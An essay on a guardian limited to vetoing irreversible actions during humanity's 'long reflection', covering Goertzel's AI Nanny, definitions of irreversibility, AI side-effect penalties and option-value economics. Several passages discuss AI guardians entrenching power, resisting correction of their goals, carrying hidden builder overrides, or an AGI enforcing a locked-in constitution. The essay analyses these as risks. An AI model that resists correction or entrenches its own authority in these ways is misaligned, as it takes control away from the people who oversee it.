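# An authority limited to blocking irreversible actions during a period of reflection

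## The proposal: a protector that can only say no

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what is of value before taking steps it cannot undo. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill did the most to popularize the idea. Settling other star systems is the usual example of a step to postpone, and redesigning human biology is another. Proposed lengths vary widely. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* lists centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (a 2019 research agenda by Hilary Greaves and colleagues), thousands or millions of years (Wei Dai), and perhaps a million years (MacAskill, in a 2018 interview).

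The case for waiting starts from past moral errors. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) quotes MacAskill's example of Aristotle, who worked hard at ethics and still defended slavery. If people today are as badly mistaken about ethics, a civilisation that spread across the galaxy now would carry those mistakes with it. MacAskill pictures some ten billion people debating moral questions for ten thousand years, a delay he thinks trivial for a species that may last for billions of years.

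Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), puts the reflection second in a sequence of three phases. Before it comes existential security, his term for a condition in which the risk of permanently destroying humanity's prospects is low and stays low. Extinction would destroy those prospects, and so would a collapse or a dystopia with no way out. *What is existential security?*, a summary of this part of the book, reproduces his arithmetic. At a steady risk of 1 per cent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has existed so far. If the risk instead fell by a tenth with each century, the chance of surviving all of them would be

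(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

or better than 90 per cent, however many centuries followed. A flat risk would also do if it were tiny enough: the summary's own example is 1 in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years. Once humanity has reached this safety and finished reflecting, it moves to Ord's third phase, achieving its potential.

Goodwill alone would probably not be enough to sustain such a period. Stocker imagines a group that expects to gain more from being first to explore the galaxy than from waiting for everyone's considered judgement, and so has a selfish reason to break off the reflection. Others can see this, so they expect somebody to break it off. The less likely they think it is to be completed, the less they lose by breaking it off themselves. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.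 Ord raised a similar problem in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020). If one country holds off on a technology, he said, others may go ahead with it and produce much the same risk. He did not recommend trying to slow technology down, and hoped instead for institutions that help humanity decide collectively.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the policing would have to go much further. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he argues that many small, correlated choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. He thinks preventing such changes for centuries would take enough global coordination to count as a world government.

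Ord wants humanity to be confident in the broad shape of its aims before "each bold and potentially irreversible action", but he does not require it to finish moral philosophy first. Minor actions can go ahead in the meantime, as can actions that people already have strong grounds to think good. He also guesses that "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" would serve security better than a single world state, which might turn totalitarian or permanently entrench bad values. Hanson's objection is strong against a rule that forbids everything hard to reverse, but it works against Ord's rule only to the extent that an accumulation of small changes counts as a bold action.

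Even the narrow rule needs a guardian to apply it. The guardian is a body, human or artificial, whose job is to protect the reflection period under a written mandate that defines what it may and may not do.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

One early design for a guardian is far from minimal. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a guardian that is an artificial general intelligence, which *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) defines as a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. The guardian would delay the Singularity, a transformation of the world by greatly superhuman intelligence, until people had worked out which kind of Singularity they wanted.

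Goertzel argues from five premises. The first four are that halting the advance of technology is impractical, that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, that people will become less able to monitor it, and that building the Nanny is much easier than building a superintelligence that would reliably turn out well. The fifth is a value judgement that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. This explains the metaphor of a nanny, who leaves when the children have grown up.

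He calls the design a simplified sketch. Below is a comparison of its clauses with a bare veto, which is a power to stop a proposal but not to replace it.

| Clause in Goertzel's sketch | Compared with a veto |
|---|---|
| Intelligence moderately above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes | Helps the Nanny judge proposals; grants no authority by itself |
| Connection to powerful worldwide surveillance, online and physical | Goes beyond it in reach, though any veto needs some means of detection |
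| Control of a massive force of robots, with links to factories, buildings and self-driving cars | Goes beyond it: the same machines that stop things can make and run them |
| A duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of basic goods | Goes beyond it: this is a programme of government |
| A duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals | Blocks, but on grounds unrelated to irreversibility |
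| A duty to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Goes beyond it: the Nanny installs a successor |
| A strong inhibition against changing its preprogrammed goals | Restrains the Nanny, and also obstructs anyone who wants to correct it |
| A strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence | Restrains the Nanny |
| A strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance | Restrains the Nanny, which itself estimates what the majority would think |
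| A duty to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest it is misreading its goals | Restrains the Nanny, which still decides whether they are right |

Each new duty also widens the Nanny's power to forbid, because the Nanny must suppress whatever threatens its other goals. Those goals include ending scarcity, so it could ban a technology for interfering with its housing or food programme, even if the technology's makers could withdraw it the next day.

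The duty to provide would also make the Nanny harder to retire. Sotala and Yampolskiy, writing about general AI systems broadly, expect these systems to become increasingly hard to replace as people come to rely on them, even if the systems stop being subservient. A population that got its food, water and medicine from the Nanny would rely on it in this way. A body that only blocked actions would leave less to replace when it was removed.

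Goertzel calls the 200 years a somewhat arbitrary figure, chosen for convenience. If researchers solved the problem of safe superintelligence after 20 years, humanity would still have to wait the other 180. If they hadn't solved it after 200, one possibility he mentions is to relaunch the Nanny for a couple of hundred more. In the abstract of his 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he describes a Nanny designed either to delay the Singularity or to forestall it eternally, which makes an end date optional.

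He admits that nobody can specify the goals precisely, and that the Nanny might misread even its duty to stay open to the possibility that it has misread them. Its builders might also hide an override that makes it obey them alone, though he thinks an open, international and democratic project would make that less likely. To the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake, he replies only "Oops." He defends the scheme as better than the alternatives he can see, just as an odious government may be better than none. That defence depends on which alternatives he considers, and he does not consider a guardian with less power.

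### The minimal guardian

The minimal guardian reverses Goertzel's design. It is a composite, put together from suggestions that different people have made for different purposes, and nobody has built one. Its parts are these:

- It has no power to command, propose, tax or build. It cannot order anyone to do anything except stop, and it has no projects of its own.
- Its veto covers irreversible actions only. An action counts as irreversible when a stated actor could not undo its effects within a stated time, at a stated cost and to a stated degree, and filling in those blanks is a problem of its own.
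- Separate bodies detect, judge and enforce. Those who watch for dangerous steps do not rule on them, and those who rule do not command the means of stopping anybody.
- A sunset clause ends the whole arrangement on a set date unless others renew it, though temporary powers have a mixed enough history that the date alone settles little.
- Several holders share the keys. A threshold key is a secret split among a number of people or institutions so that, say, any five of nine must act together to use it.

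Suppose a company plans to send self-copying probes to other stars. The detecting body learns of the plan and refers it to the judging body, which decides only whether the launch meets the mandate's definition of irreversible. It has no authority to decide whether settling the stars is a good idea. If the launch does not meet the definition, it goes ahead. If it does, the judges issue a veto and the key holders enforce it. The guardian never tells the company what to build instead. The company can propose a version that can be recalled, or wait until the period of reflection has produced a conclusion on the matter.

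The last part of the list leaves much depending on what happens by default when the holders don't decide. If five of the nine must act to block a launch, it proceeds whenever they are absent, divided or bribed into inaction, but if five must act to release it, the same inaction stops it. The choice of default can matter as much as the wording of the mandate. A guardian that blocks by default can prevent things by doing nothing, which makes it stronger than a list of its formal powers would suggest.

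Several parts of this proposal have advocates. Ord's bare minimum of constraints supports a short mandate. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill lists ways to keep civilisation's options open, including making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about space.

In *The Chamber of No*, the economist Bryan Caplan proposes a similar institution for domestic politics, a review board that could block legislation but not pass it. Its members would serve long terms, like the governors of the US Federal Reserve, or for life, like the justices of the Supreme Court, so that elections would not change the board along with the rest of the government. Caplan offers the board as insurance against bad future laws. He bases his rule for choosing members on Kenneth Rogoff's work on central banks, which showed that a society whose politics lean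 towards inflation can do better by appointing central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does. By the same reasoning, Caplan says, voters who want protection from bad laws should fill the chamber with libertarians, because they start from the view that government policies tend to be bad.

Unlike the minimal guardian, Caplan's chamber may veto any law, reversible or not, and has no expiry date. Its restraint comes from the choice of members, and here Caplan borrows a warning from Rogoff. A central bank that cared only about inflation would hit its target but respond very badly to a supply shock. Similarly, a chamber of extreme libertarians would veto everything. A guardian that gave infinite weight to avoiding irreversible steps would have the same defect. In an emergency, every available course, including doing nothing, may permanently close off some option, and a body that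 can only refuse cannot choose the least bad course.

### Why so little power

One reason for the limit is that a weaker guardian has less power to abuse. Stocker and Hanson both expect a protected reflection to bring authoritarian or world government, and Ord similarly fears a world with a single point of control. A body without money, factories or the right to give orders is poorly equipped to become that government. It also has fewer means of entrenching itself. This matters because of what MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls lock-in escape velocity, in which a short period of entrenched power turns into a longer one. Lock-in here means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some feature of society.

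A protector with few powers can still do harm. Hanson points out that if ending the reflection requires a strong consensus, any small group can block the ending, and by then people may have grown so used to a static world that they think it ideal. The regime could then go on forever. A protector that can only veto is vulnerable to this failure unless its mandate bars it from vetoing its own dissolution.

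The other reason is that people who disagree about the best future might still accept a rule that nobody may close off the futures the others hope for. Goertzel's Nanny would require much more agreement, because its programme includes abolishing involuntary death. Stocker, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, doubts that people can agree on such a programme, because the Classical and Christian ideals have shaped the same civilisation for two thousand years and nobody has managed to build a state on one without violating the other. If Berlin is right, a guardian with no programme has an advantage over one that needs a shared programme.

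The advantage has limits, because delay also favours some values over others. Someone who thinks it urgent to settle space loses a little with every year of the veto. Stocker adds that ten thousand years of reflection would require some 500 generations to give up gains for people more remote from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. If the authority promises only to block actions, the dispute narrows to which actions can wait and for how long. That is probably easier to settle than a dispute about the purpose of civilisation, although neither Stocker nor Ord offers evidence on how much easier.

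Both reasons assume that the limit holds in practice, so the case for a minimal guardian depends on whether anyone can define its mandate, enforce the limits and end the guardian's authority. If "irreversible" comes to cover any large change, the narrow mandate becomes a general power to govern by veto. If the guardian also has the final say on what its mandate means, it sets its own limits, as Goertzel's Nanny would. An expiry date protects people only if those who benefit from the guardian cannot keep extending it. Stocker's objection applies even before the guardian starts work, because creating a power that can stop everyone else may itself be an irreversible step that the reflection was supposed to consider first.

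## What makes an action irreversible

The word "irreversible" alone would not limit a guardian. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that every loss is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody will ever have that oil during those years. A guardian with power over everything irreversible could block both the tennis and the drilling, and each of its vetoes would be irreversible too.

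Whether an action counts as irreversible depends largely on how it is described. Sunstein imagines a government that builds a highway in upstate New York in May. The government can tear up the road later, but nobody can undo the use of that land in that month. A guardian that may choose the description can therefore decide whether the action counts as irreversible.

The handbook chapter *Irreversible Loss* (2022) answers the objection that the notion of irreversible loss is empty by proposing a more sensible conception of it. It also gives three reasons to avoid some irreversible losses: people may want their options open later, they care about certain goods lasting beyond their own lives, and they may owe something to future generations. The authority's mandate needs a definition of "irreversible" that is narrow enough to exclude the tennis example but still covers losses that matter for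 reasons like these.

### What people mean by the word

Sunstein thinks that people who warn of irreversible harm mean either a loss of flexibility or the loss of something qualitatively distinct. Flexibility matters because a person who expects to know more later has a reason to pay something now to keep a choice open. Economists call the value of keeping it open option value. A species of tiger is an example of something qualitatively distinct, because it is not interchangeable with a sum of money. Sunstein claims only that people value such things in a different way, not that the things are infinitely valuable. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applies both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

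These conceptions would give a guardian different jobs. A veto meant to preserve flexibility makes sense for as long as people expect to learn something that bears on the choice, but one meant to protect something unique has no natural end, since the tiger will be just as unique after the reflection as before it. Flexibility is therefore the better basis for a temporary guardian. Uniqueness still matters when someone offers a replacement and the guardian has to decide whether it counts as reversing the loss.

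Permanence alone is not a good reason for a veto. Sunstein notes that the loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody wants special precautions against it. He considers one reading in which irreversibility only amplifies a harm that is already serious. In another, common in economics, it means a cost that nobody can recover. Money spent on advertising is irreversible in this sense, while money spent on a bond is not, because the bond can be sold again. Many precautions are also irreversible by that test. For example, a factory cannot get back what it spent on equipment to cut its emissions. Sunstein concludes that several of the options in a decision often carry irreversible losses.

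*The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term, and examines whether each only describes the world or also evaluates it. The thermodynamic sense is the clearest case of description, because a burnt match stays burnt whatever anyone values. The medical sense seems partly evaluative, because a doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible is comparing the patient with a healthy state worth restoring. The economic sense can simply describe money that an investor will not recover, but it becomes evaluative when someone has to judge which costs of reversal are too high. A guardian can't use the thermodynamic sense, because even lighting a match would count as irreversible, so its mandate will contain some value judgements however carefully its drafters write it.

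Scientists often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) searched 14,705 database records and read 996 articles in full. The concept played a substantive part in the argument or results of 91 articles, and 74.7 per cent of those gave no definition. Another 319 used the word only in passing, and 38.1 per cent of those contained a warning. One article distinguished "irreversible" changes from "permanently irreversible" ones. The review covers natural science in English and leaves out law and politics, but it suggests that an authority that blocks irreversible actions could not simply borrow a settled scientific meaning.

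Buhr and colleagues find two uses of "irreversible" in this literature. A change is irreversible in the relative sense if nothing will reverse it within the period or area that people care about, though it may reverse beyond that. A lost ice sheet, for example, might return on a geological timescale. A change is irreversible in the categorical sense if it can never be reversed, and extinction is the standard example. Even what counts as categorically irreversible can change, since the promoters of de-extinction technology claim they will be able to bring species back.

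In the relative sense, whether an action is irreversible depends on the period chosen. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political" horizon of less than 100 years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Damage that heals in 500 years is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the ethical one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has changed its definition. Its fifth assessment compared the time a system needs to recover with the time it took to change, while its sixth compares recovery time with whatever timescale is of interest. If a forest burns in a week and grows back in 60 years, the loss is irreversible under the older definition, because regrowth takes far longer than the fire did, but reversible under the newer one on a timescale of centuries. Both definitions count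 only natural recovery, not replanting.

### Irreversibility and lock-in

People who write about the very long term more often use the term "lock-in" than "irreversibility". In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't predict such things as the weather. Their examples include human extinction and a wave of space colonisation in which independent groups set off in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

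This definition covers cases that a test of whether an action can be undone would miss. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes powerful people who keep shaping a society in a particular way indefinitely. They could change their minds at any time, so the situation is not strictly inescapable, but they never do. He calls the definition the best he knows but admits that it draws no sharp boundary, because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant". If ten forms of world government each have a 10 per cent chance of prevailing and a treaty raises one of them to 30 per cent, people will disagree about whether that is lock-in or diplomacy.

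Lock-in is also the wrong trigger for a veto, for two reasons. First, it would miss some losses that many people consider irreversible, such as the burning of a painting, because they leave the long-run future almost as open as before. Second, the reflection may be meant to reduce uncertainty. If humanity reached a well-founded agreement about its aims, the range of likely futures would shrink, and a guardian that vetoed every fall in uncertainty would block the agreement. The definition is more useful for sorting actions that nobody could undo by whether they matter for the long run.

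### A definition with four blanks

Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, define irreversibility relative to a particular party, which lets them avoid concluding that everything is irreversible or that nothing is. A change is irreversible for a party if it meets three conditions. First, its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer. Second, the party has no means of undoing them and cannot acquire any. Third, the change either destroys something the party has reason to consider irreplaceable or creates something it has reason to think has no functional equivalent. They apply the idea to the 99-year leases on farmland that Tanzania's government granted to foreign investors. A smallholder who farmed the land will not live to see such a lease end, although the country can outlast it.

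A guardian's mandate can use the same approach if its drafters fill in four blanks beforehand: the actor, the time, the cost and the degree of restoration. In symbols, let r(A, T, C) be the largest share of the effects that actor A could undo within time T at a cost of no more than C. With D as the required degree, the action is irreversible when

r(A, T, C) < D

A more capable actor, more time or a bigger budget raises r, so the veto covers fewer actions. A stricter standard of restoration raises D, so the veto covers more. The people who set these four values therefore decide how much power the guardian has.

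The degree is the hardest of the four to measure. According to Sunstein (2018), *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, a loss can be irreparable if the available remedy is not enough, or perhaps if outsiders can never know whether it is enough. A replanted forest may have the right number of trees and still lack whatever the people who lived near the old one valued.

Six cases illustrate the definition. In all of them, the actor is the whole of humanity working together, the time is 100 years, the cost is 1 per cent of the world's output over that time, and the degree is a functional equivalent of what people had before. These values are arbitrary, but applying the definition requires some values.

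#### The extinction of a species

Suppose a dam floods the last habitat of a frog species. Humanity cannot bring the species back with present methods, however much it spends. But the loss is reversible if another frog that eats the same insects counts as a functional equivalent. Pols and Romijn make a similar point about the Javan rhinoceros. Another large herbivore might fill its place in the ecosystem, but people who value the species for itself would not accept a substitute. Whether a loss is irreversible therefore depends on how much must be restored. Even if the loss is irreversible, the mandate needs a threshold of seriousness for deciding whether losing one frog species justifies a worldwide veto.

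#### Self-replicating probes

MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Ships sent after them could not plausibly bring them all back, but a radio order might, because the craft he describes would build telescopes to receive further instructions. The launch is therefore reversible only as long as the probes and their descendants follow such orders. Sending an order to a colony 60 light years away and receiving confirmation would take 120 years, so the launch fails the 100-year test even if every probe follows the order.

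#### An unamendable constitution

A clause that forbids amendment does not stop people who are willing to ignore it. Under the chosen values, a constitution on paper is reversible, although reversing it might take a revolution. MacAskill describes a much tougher version, in which a dominant power trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to enforce the constitution, makes the military and police robots obey it, stores copies in many places, and periodically reloads the original to check its successors for drift. Nobody could then expect to undo the arrangement within the budget. To tell the two versions apart, a guardian would have to examine how the constitution is enforced, since its text would be much the same in both.

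Whether a change is irreversible also depends on who would have to reverse it. Pols and Romijn give the example of laws against gay people, which a government could repeal but the people harmed by them could not. They call such a change locally irreversible, and they call a change universally irreversible if all of humanity together could not undo it. An authority that could block only universally irreversible changes would have no power over these laws, but one that could block any change an affected person could not undo would be able to block most legislation.

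#### Publishing a dangerous design

Once the plans for a weapon or a pathogen have spread, no one can make every reader forget them or find every copy. The spread is irreversible on any plausible set of values, but its effects may not be, because governments can restrict the materials and doctors may develop a vaccine. An authority with a mandate to prevent the irreversible spread of information would block publication, whereas one with a mandate to prevent irreversible harm would first have to assess how good the defences are and whether the information would come out anyway. If another laboratory was going to publish the same design next year, a veto would delay its spread by a year at most.

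#### A large population of new minds

Suppose a company wants to create a billion digital people who would have the same moral rights as anyone else. This may be physically the easiest of the six actions to undo, since somebody could switch off the computers. But that would be mass killing, so a decent society could not treat it as an available remedy. The definition must therefore count wrongs as well as money in the cost of undoing an action. Pols and Romijn's definition covers irreversible acts of creation, such as producing nuclear waste, as well as acts of destruction. But the guardian must decide whether the new minds have rights before it can judge whether anyone could undo their creation, and whether they have rights is the kind of moral question humanity would be taking time to reflect on.

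#### Delaying a cure

A veto can itself be irreversible. Suppose a treatment for a disease that kills 200,000 people a year makes inheritable changes to human biology, so the guardian blocks it for five years while experts study the risks. If the treatment would have worked for everyone, a million people die who would otherwise have lived, and no actor can ever reverse those deaths, even partly, whatever resources it has.

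The guardian's drafters could avoid this result by counting only actions and treating a veto as leaving things as they were. But people who would have had the treatment are dead because of the veto, and ignoring those deaths means taking a side in an old moral dispute about doing harm and allowing it. Alternatively, the guardian could compare the irreversible losses on each side. That would require weighing lives now against risks to later generations, a much larger job than determining whether something can be undone. Pols and Romijn illustrate the problem with a case in which the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, which can be saved only by killing the tigers. One species will disappear either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer either course.

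### Formulas for artificial agents

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers in AI safety tried to turn similar ideas into formulas. They wanted to stop an artificial agent from doing damage that its designers had forgotten to forbid. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind introduced relative reachability in 2018. It compares the situations an agent can still reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing, and it penalises the agent for whatever has become harder to reach:

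penalty = average over all situations s of max(0, R₀(s) − R₁(s))

Here R₀(s) is how easily the agent could reach s after doing nothing, and R₁(s) is how easily it can reach s after the action.

For example, a robot on a grid of squares has a box in its way. It can push the box onto open floor and later push it back, or push it into a corner and never get it out. The only box positions that count are the starting square, the open floor and the corner. Each position scores 0.9^n, where n is the number of pushes needed to get the box there, or 0 if the robot cannot get it there.

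| Position of the box | Score if the robot does nothing | Score after a push onto open floor | Score after a push into the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it started | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Open floor | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Corner | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.063 | 0.633 |

The penalty for the push into the corner is ten times the penalty for the push onto open floor. A robot with this penalty will choose the open floor unless the corner is much more useful for its task, even though it has no instructions about corners.

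Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces the situations with a set of auxiliary goals. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal, compared with doing nothing. It counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that suddenly becomes able to do far more may also be dangerous. Counting gains would suit a guardian, because its makers should worry about growth in its powers as much as about the damage it does.

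The formulas are otherwise poorly suited to a guardian because they measure what the agent itself can still reach. A robot that locks people out of a building and keeps the key loses none of its own options. A guardian would have to measure humanity's options, which nobody can list like the squares of a grid, and someone would have to decide which of them matter.

The choice of comparison also causes problems. Krakovna and colleagues showed that a robot that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause, such as a person eating food from a conveyor belt. They treated this as a fault and instead compared the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But a guardian's only job is to prevent other people's irreversible changes, so it needs the starting-state comparison. Only the limits in its mandate can then keep it from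 interfering with ordinary acts such as eating.

More recent proposals put less weight on a single penalty. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps a version of attainable utility preservation as one of five separate objectives and ranks it above the agent's task. Shu and Wei's *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) limits authority instead of measuring side effects. It defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political, and would give AI systems no authority to carry them out. It also offers a theorem that humans would keep control under this and two further conditions. The proof is weak because one condition lets an AI system's authority to expand itself keep growing at a small fixed rate, which over unlimited time passes any ceiling. The definition also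 leaves open how large the cost of reversal must be, which is one of the things a mandate has to specify.

### A general standard or a closed list

The drafters could instead write a closed list of forbidden acts. They could draw on MacAskill's essay, which describes seven mechanisms that could make early choices last. Some of these correspond to an act that a guardian could block. MacAskill wrote the essay to show that people today can influence the distant future, however, and did not propose banning everything in it.

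| MacAskill's mechanism | An act a list could forbid | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-based institutions | Giving an AGI the permanent task of enforcing a constitution or treaty | Also blocks treaties that both sides want in order to avoid war |
| Immortality | Offering treatments that end ageing, or running digital minds indefinitely | Blocks a cure, and people die waiting for it |
| Designing beings | Creating minds with built-in loyalty to a ruler or creed | Milder shaping of values resembles ordinary upbringing |
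| Strong self-modification | Making one's own beliefs or preferences impossible to change | Requires control over what people do to their own minds |
| Extreme technological advancement | None: it is the sum of many discoveries | A ban would have to cover research in general |
| Global concentration of power | Founding a world government, perhaps | Power can also concentrate without any founding act, and the guardian may add to it |
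| Lasting advantage of defence over attack | Claiming star systems that nobody could later take away | The advantage itself may come from technology that no one chose for that purpose |

The list makes it easier to tell in advance what the guardian may block. A company that plans to breed drought-resistant wheat can see that wheat is not on it. Under the general standard, the same company would have to predict how the guardian will judge the spread of the wheat's genes into wild grasses. Proposers can also argue about a listed act without first agreeing on the four values, and if the guardian blocks an act that isn't on the list, anyone can see that it has exceeded its powers.

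But a list covers only what its drafters thought of. None of the seven rows covers publishing a dangerous design, one of the clearest irreversible acts among the six cases. People can also work around the wording, for instance by launching probes that cannot copy themselves and sending them the instructions for copying later. The general standard would catch both, but it would give the guardian more discretion, which the minimal design tries to reduce.

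Shu and Wei combine the two methods by following their general definition with examples: the use of force, the shutdown of critical infrastructure, binding adjudication, large financial liquidations and the release of self-propagating code. The examples only illustrate the definition, so they do not limit it. "Binding adjudication" is also very broad, since it covers final court judgments and, if the guardian were an AI system with the last word, the guardian's own vetoes.

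A mandate could combine the list and the standard, letting the guardian block an act only if it is on the list and also irreversible under the four-part test. The guardian could not block the wheat, which is not on the list, or a recallable probe that stayed close to Earth, which counts as reversible under the test. This version fits a minimal guardian best, since either condition can stop the guardian from acting. It would still miss lock-in that builds up through many steps, each reversible when taken. It would also let through any new kind of irreversible act until someone amended the list, and if the guardian could amend the list itself, the list would no longer limit it.

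## What waiting is worth: economic models of irreversible choice

A definition of "irreversible" determines which acts a guardian may block, but not when blocking one is worth the delay. Economists have studied that question since the 1970s. They first considered whether to develop wild land, and later applied the same reasoning to factories and other investments that a firm cannot reverse.

### Quasi-option value

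Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the central idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Suppose the owner of a valley does not know how much people will value it in its natural state. An owner who waits and then learns that it is precious can leave it alone. For an owner who has already built on it, the same knowledge comes too late. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value:

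quasi-option value = W₁ − W₀

Here W₁ is the value of waiting and choosing later with whatever new information has arrived, and W₀ is the value of waiting and choosing later with only today's information.

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, call the same quantity option value and show that under their assumptions it is never negative, because someone who receives new information can always ignore it. They give the example of a wild perennial grass related to corn, which botanists found in a remote part of Mexico slated for development. Farmers have to replant corn every year, and a successful hybrid might save American farmers some $4 billion a year, a figure that Fisher and Krutilla call highly conjectural. If the developers had arrived before the botanists, they would have destroyed the grass without anyone knowing about its potential use.

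### A worked example

Suppose an irreversible act yields 10 immediately. Later, with equal probability, it turns out either well, adding 100, or badly, subtracting 80. Anyone who waits gives up the initial 10.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 + ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the answer, then act only if it is good | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 | 50 |

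The quasi-option value is 50 − 10 = 40. It equals the loss that knowledge would prevent, a one-in-two chance of losing 80.

This is the value of information to someone who has already decided to wait. Someone who can still act today gains only 50 − 20 = 30 from the prospect of learning, because without it their best plan is to act now for a payoff of 20. Fisher and Krutilla make the same distinction when they describe option value as a conditional value of information.

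So far the answer is certain to arrive. Let q be the probability that a period of reflection settles the question. Waiting is then worth

50q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 40q

which exceeds 20 only when q is greater than 0.25. If people think reflection has a one-in-ten chance of settling the matter, waiting is worth 14, and a guardian that vetoes the act makes everyone worse off by 6.

Reflection might also produce the wrong answer. Suppose it always delivers a verdict, which is correct with probability r. Acting only on a favourable verdict is worth 90r − 40, so waiting beats acting now only if r is above two-thirds. A debate that reached the right verdict 60 per cent of the time would be more accurate than a coin toss, but not accurate enough to justify waiting.

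If the bad outcome were a gain of 20 instead of a loss of 80, the act would be just as irreversible, but nothing anyone could learn would change the decision. The quasi-option value would be zero, and waiting would only lose 10. Irreversibility therefore justifies a veto only when there is also a fair chance of learning something that would lead people to decide differently.

Expected learning is the only one of these justifications that fits the minimal guardian's mandate. An act can be bad enough on average to refuse even if nobody will ever learn more about it, but refusing it for that reason requires judging whether the act is a good idea, which the guardian has no authority to do.

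### Real options

Economists who study business investment use the same reasoning, which they call real options. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, starts from the observation that for most investment spending, the firm cannot get the money back but can usually postpone the decision until it knows more about prices and costs. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* develops the theory at length, treating the opportunity to invest like a financial call option, a right to buy something at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up the option and can no longer wait for more information before deciding.

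Let V be the present value of what a project is expected to earn, I the cost that the firm cannot recover, and F the value of keeping the option to invest later. A simple cost-benefit rule is to invest when V is greater than I. The real-options rule is to invest only when

V − I > F

In the worked example, V − I is 20 and F is 10 + 40q, which gives the same threshold of 0.25. Calculations from the mid-1980s showed that the option to wait can be worth so much that, in many cases, a firm should go ahead only once a project's present value is at least double its direct cost.

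More uncertainty makes the option more valuable. If the outcomes in the example were +200 and −180, the average would still be 10 and acting now would still be worth 20, but the quasi-option value would rise from 40 to 90. Waiting would then break even with a one-in-nine chance of learning the answer. This is the best argument for a long reflection in these models, because its advocates think the stakes are enormous. The argument works only if the loss from delay stays small while the stakes grow, and people who want to settle the galaxy think that loss is enormous too.

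The theory also helps determine how long a veto should last. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. The same test applies each time the decision comes up. Suppose the choice in the example comes up every century. If people expect a 40 per cent chance of an answer in the coming century, waiting is worth 26 and the veto should stand. If the debate later stalls and they put the chance at 10 per cent, waiting is worth 14 and the veto should lapse, even though the question is still unanswered.

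Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, cites this literature to argue that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early because they miss the value of keeping options open. That is true of a system that compares acting now only with never acting. But the worked example calculates the option value using only expected values, and a system that counts waiting as one of its choices will calculate it correctly without a separate principle of caution.

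### When better information does not favour caution

Epstein's (1980) *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* examined how far the result extends. In his model, a person makes a first choice x₁, observes a signal Y about an uncertain future Z, and then makes a second choice x₂. One signal is more informative than another if everyone who wants to know about Z would do at least as well with the first. Epstein compared the best x₁ under a more informative signal with the best x₁ under a less informative one.

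The intuition always holds in the simplest case, where someone either acts or doesn't, and acting also settles the second choice. Better information raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of acting unchanged, so it can never turn a decision to wait into a decision to act. Launching self-copying probes is roughly this kind of choice.

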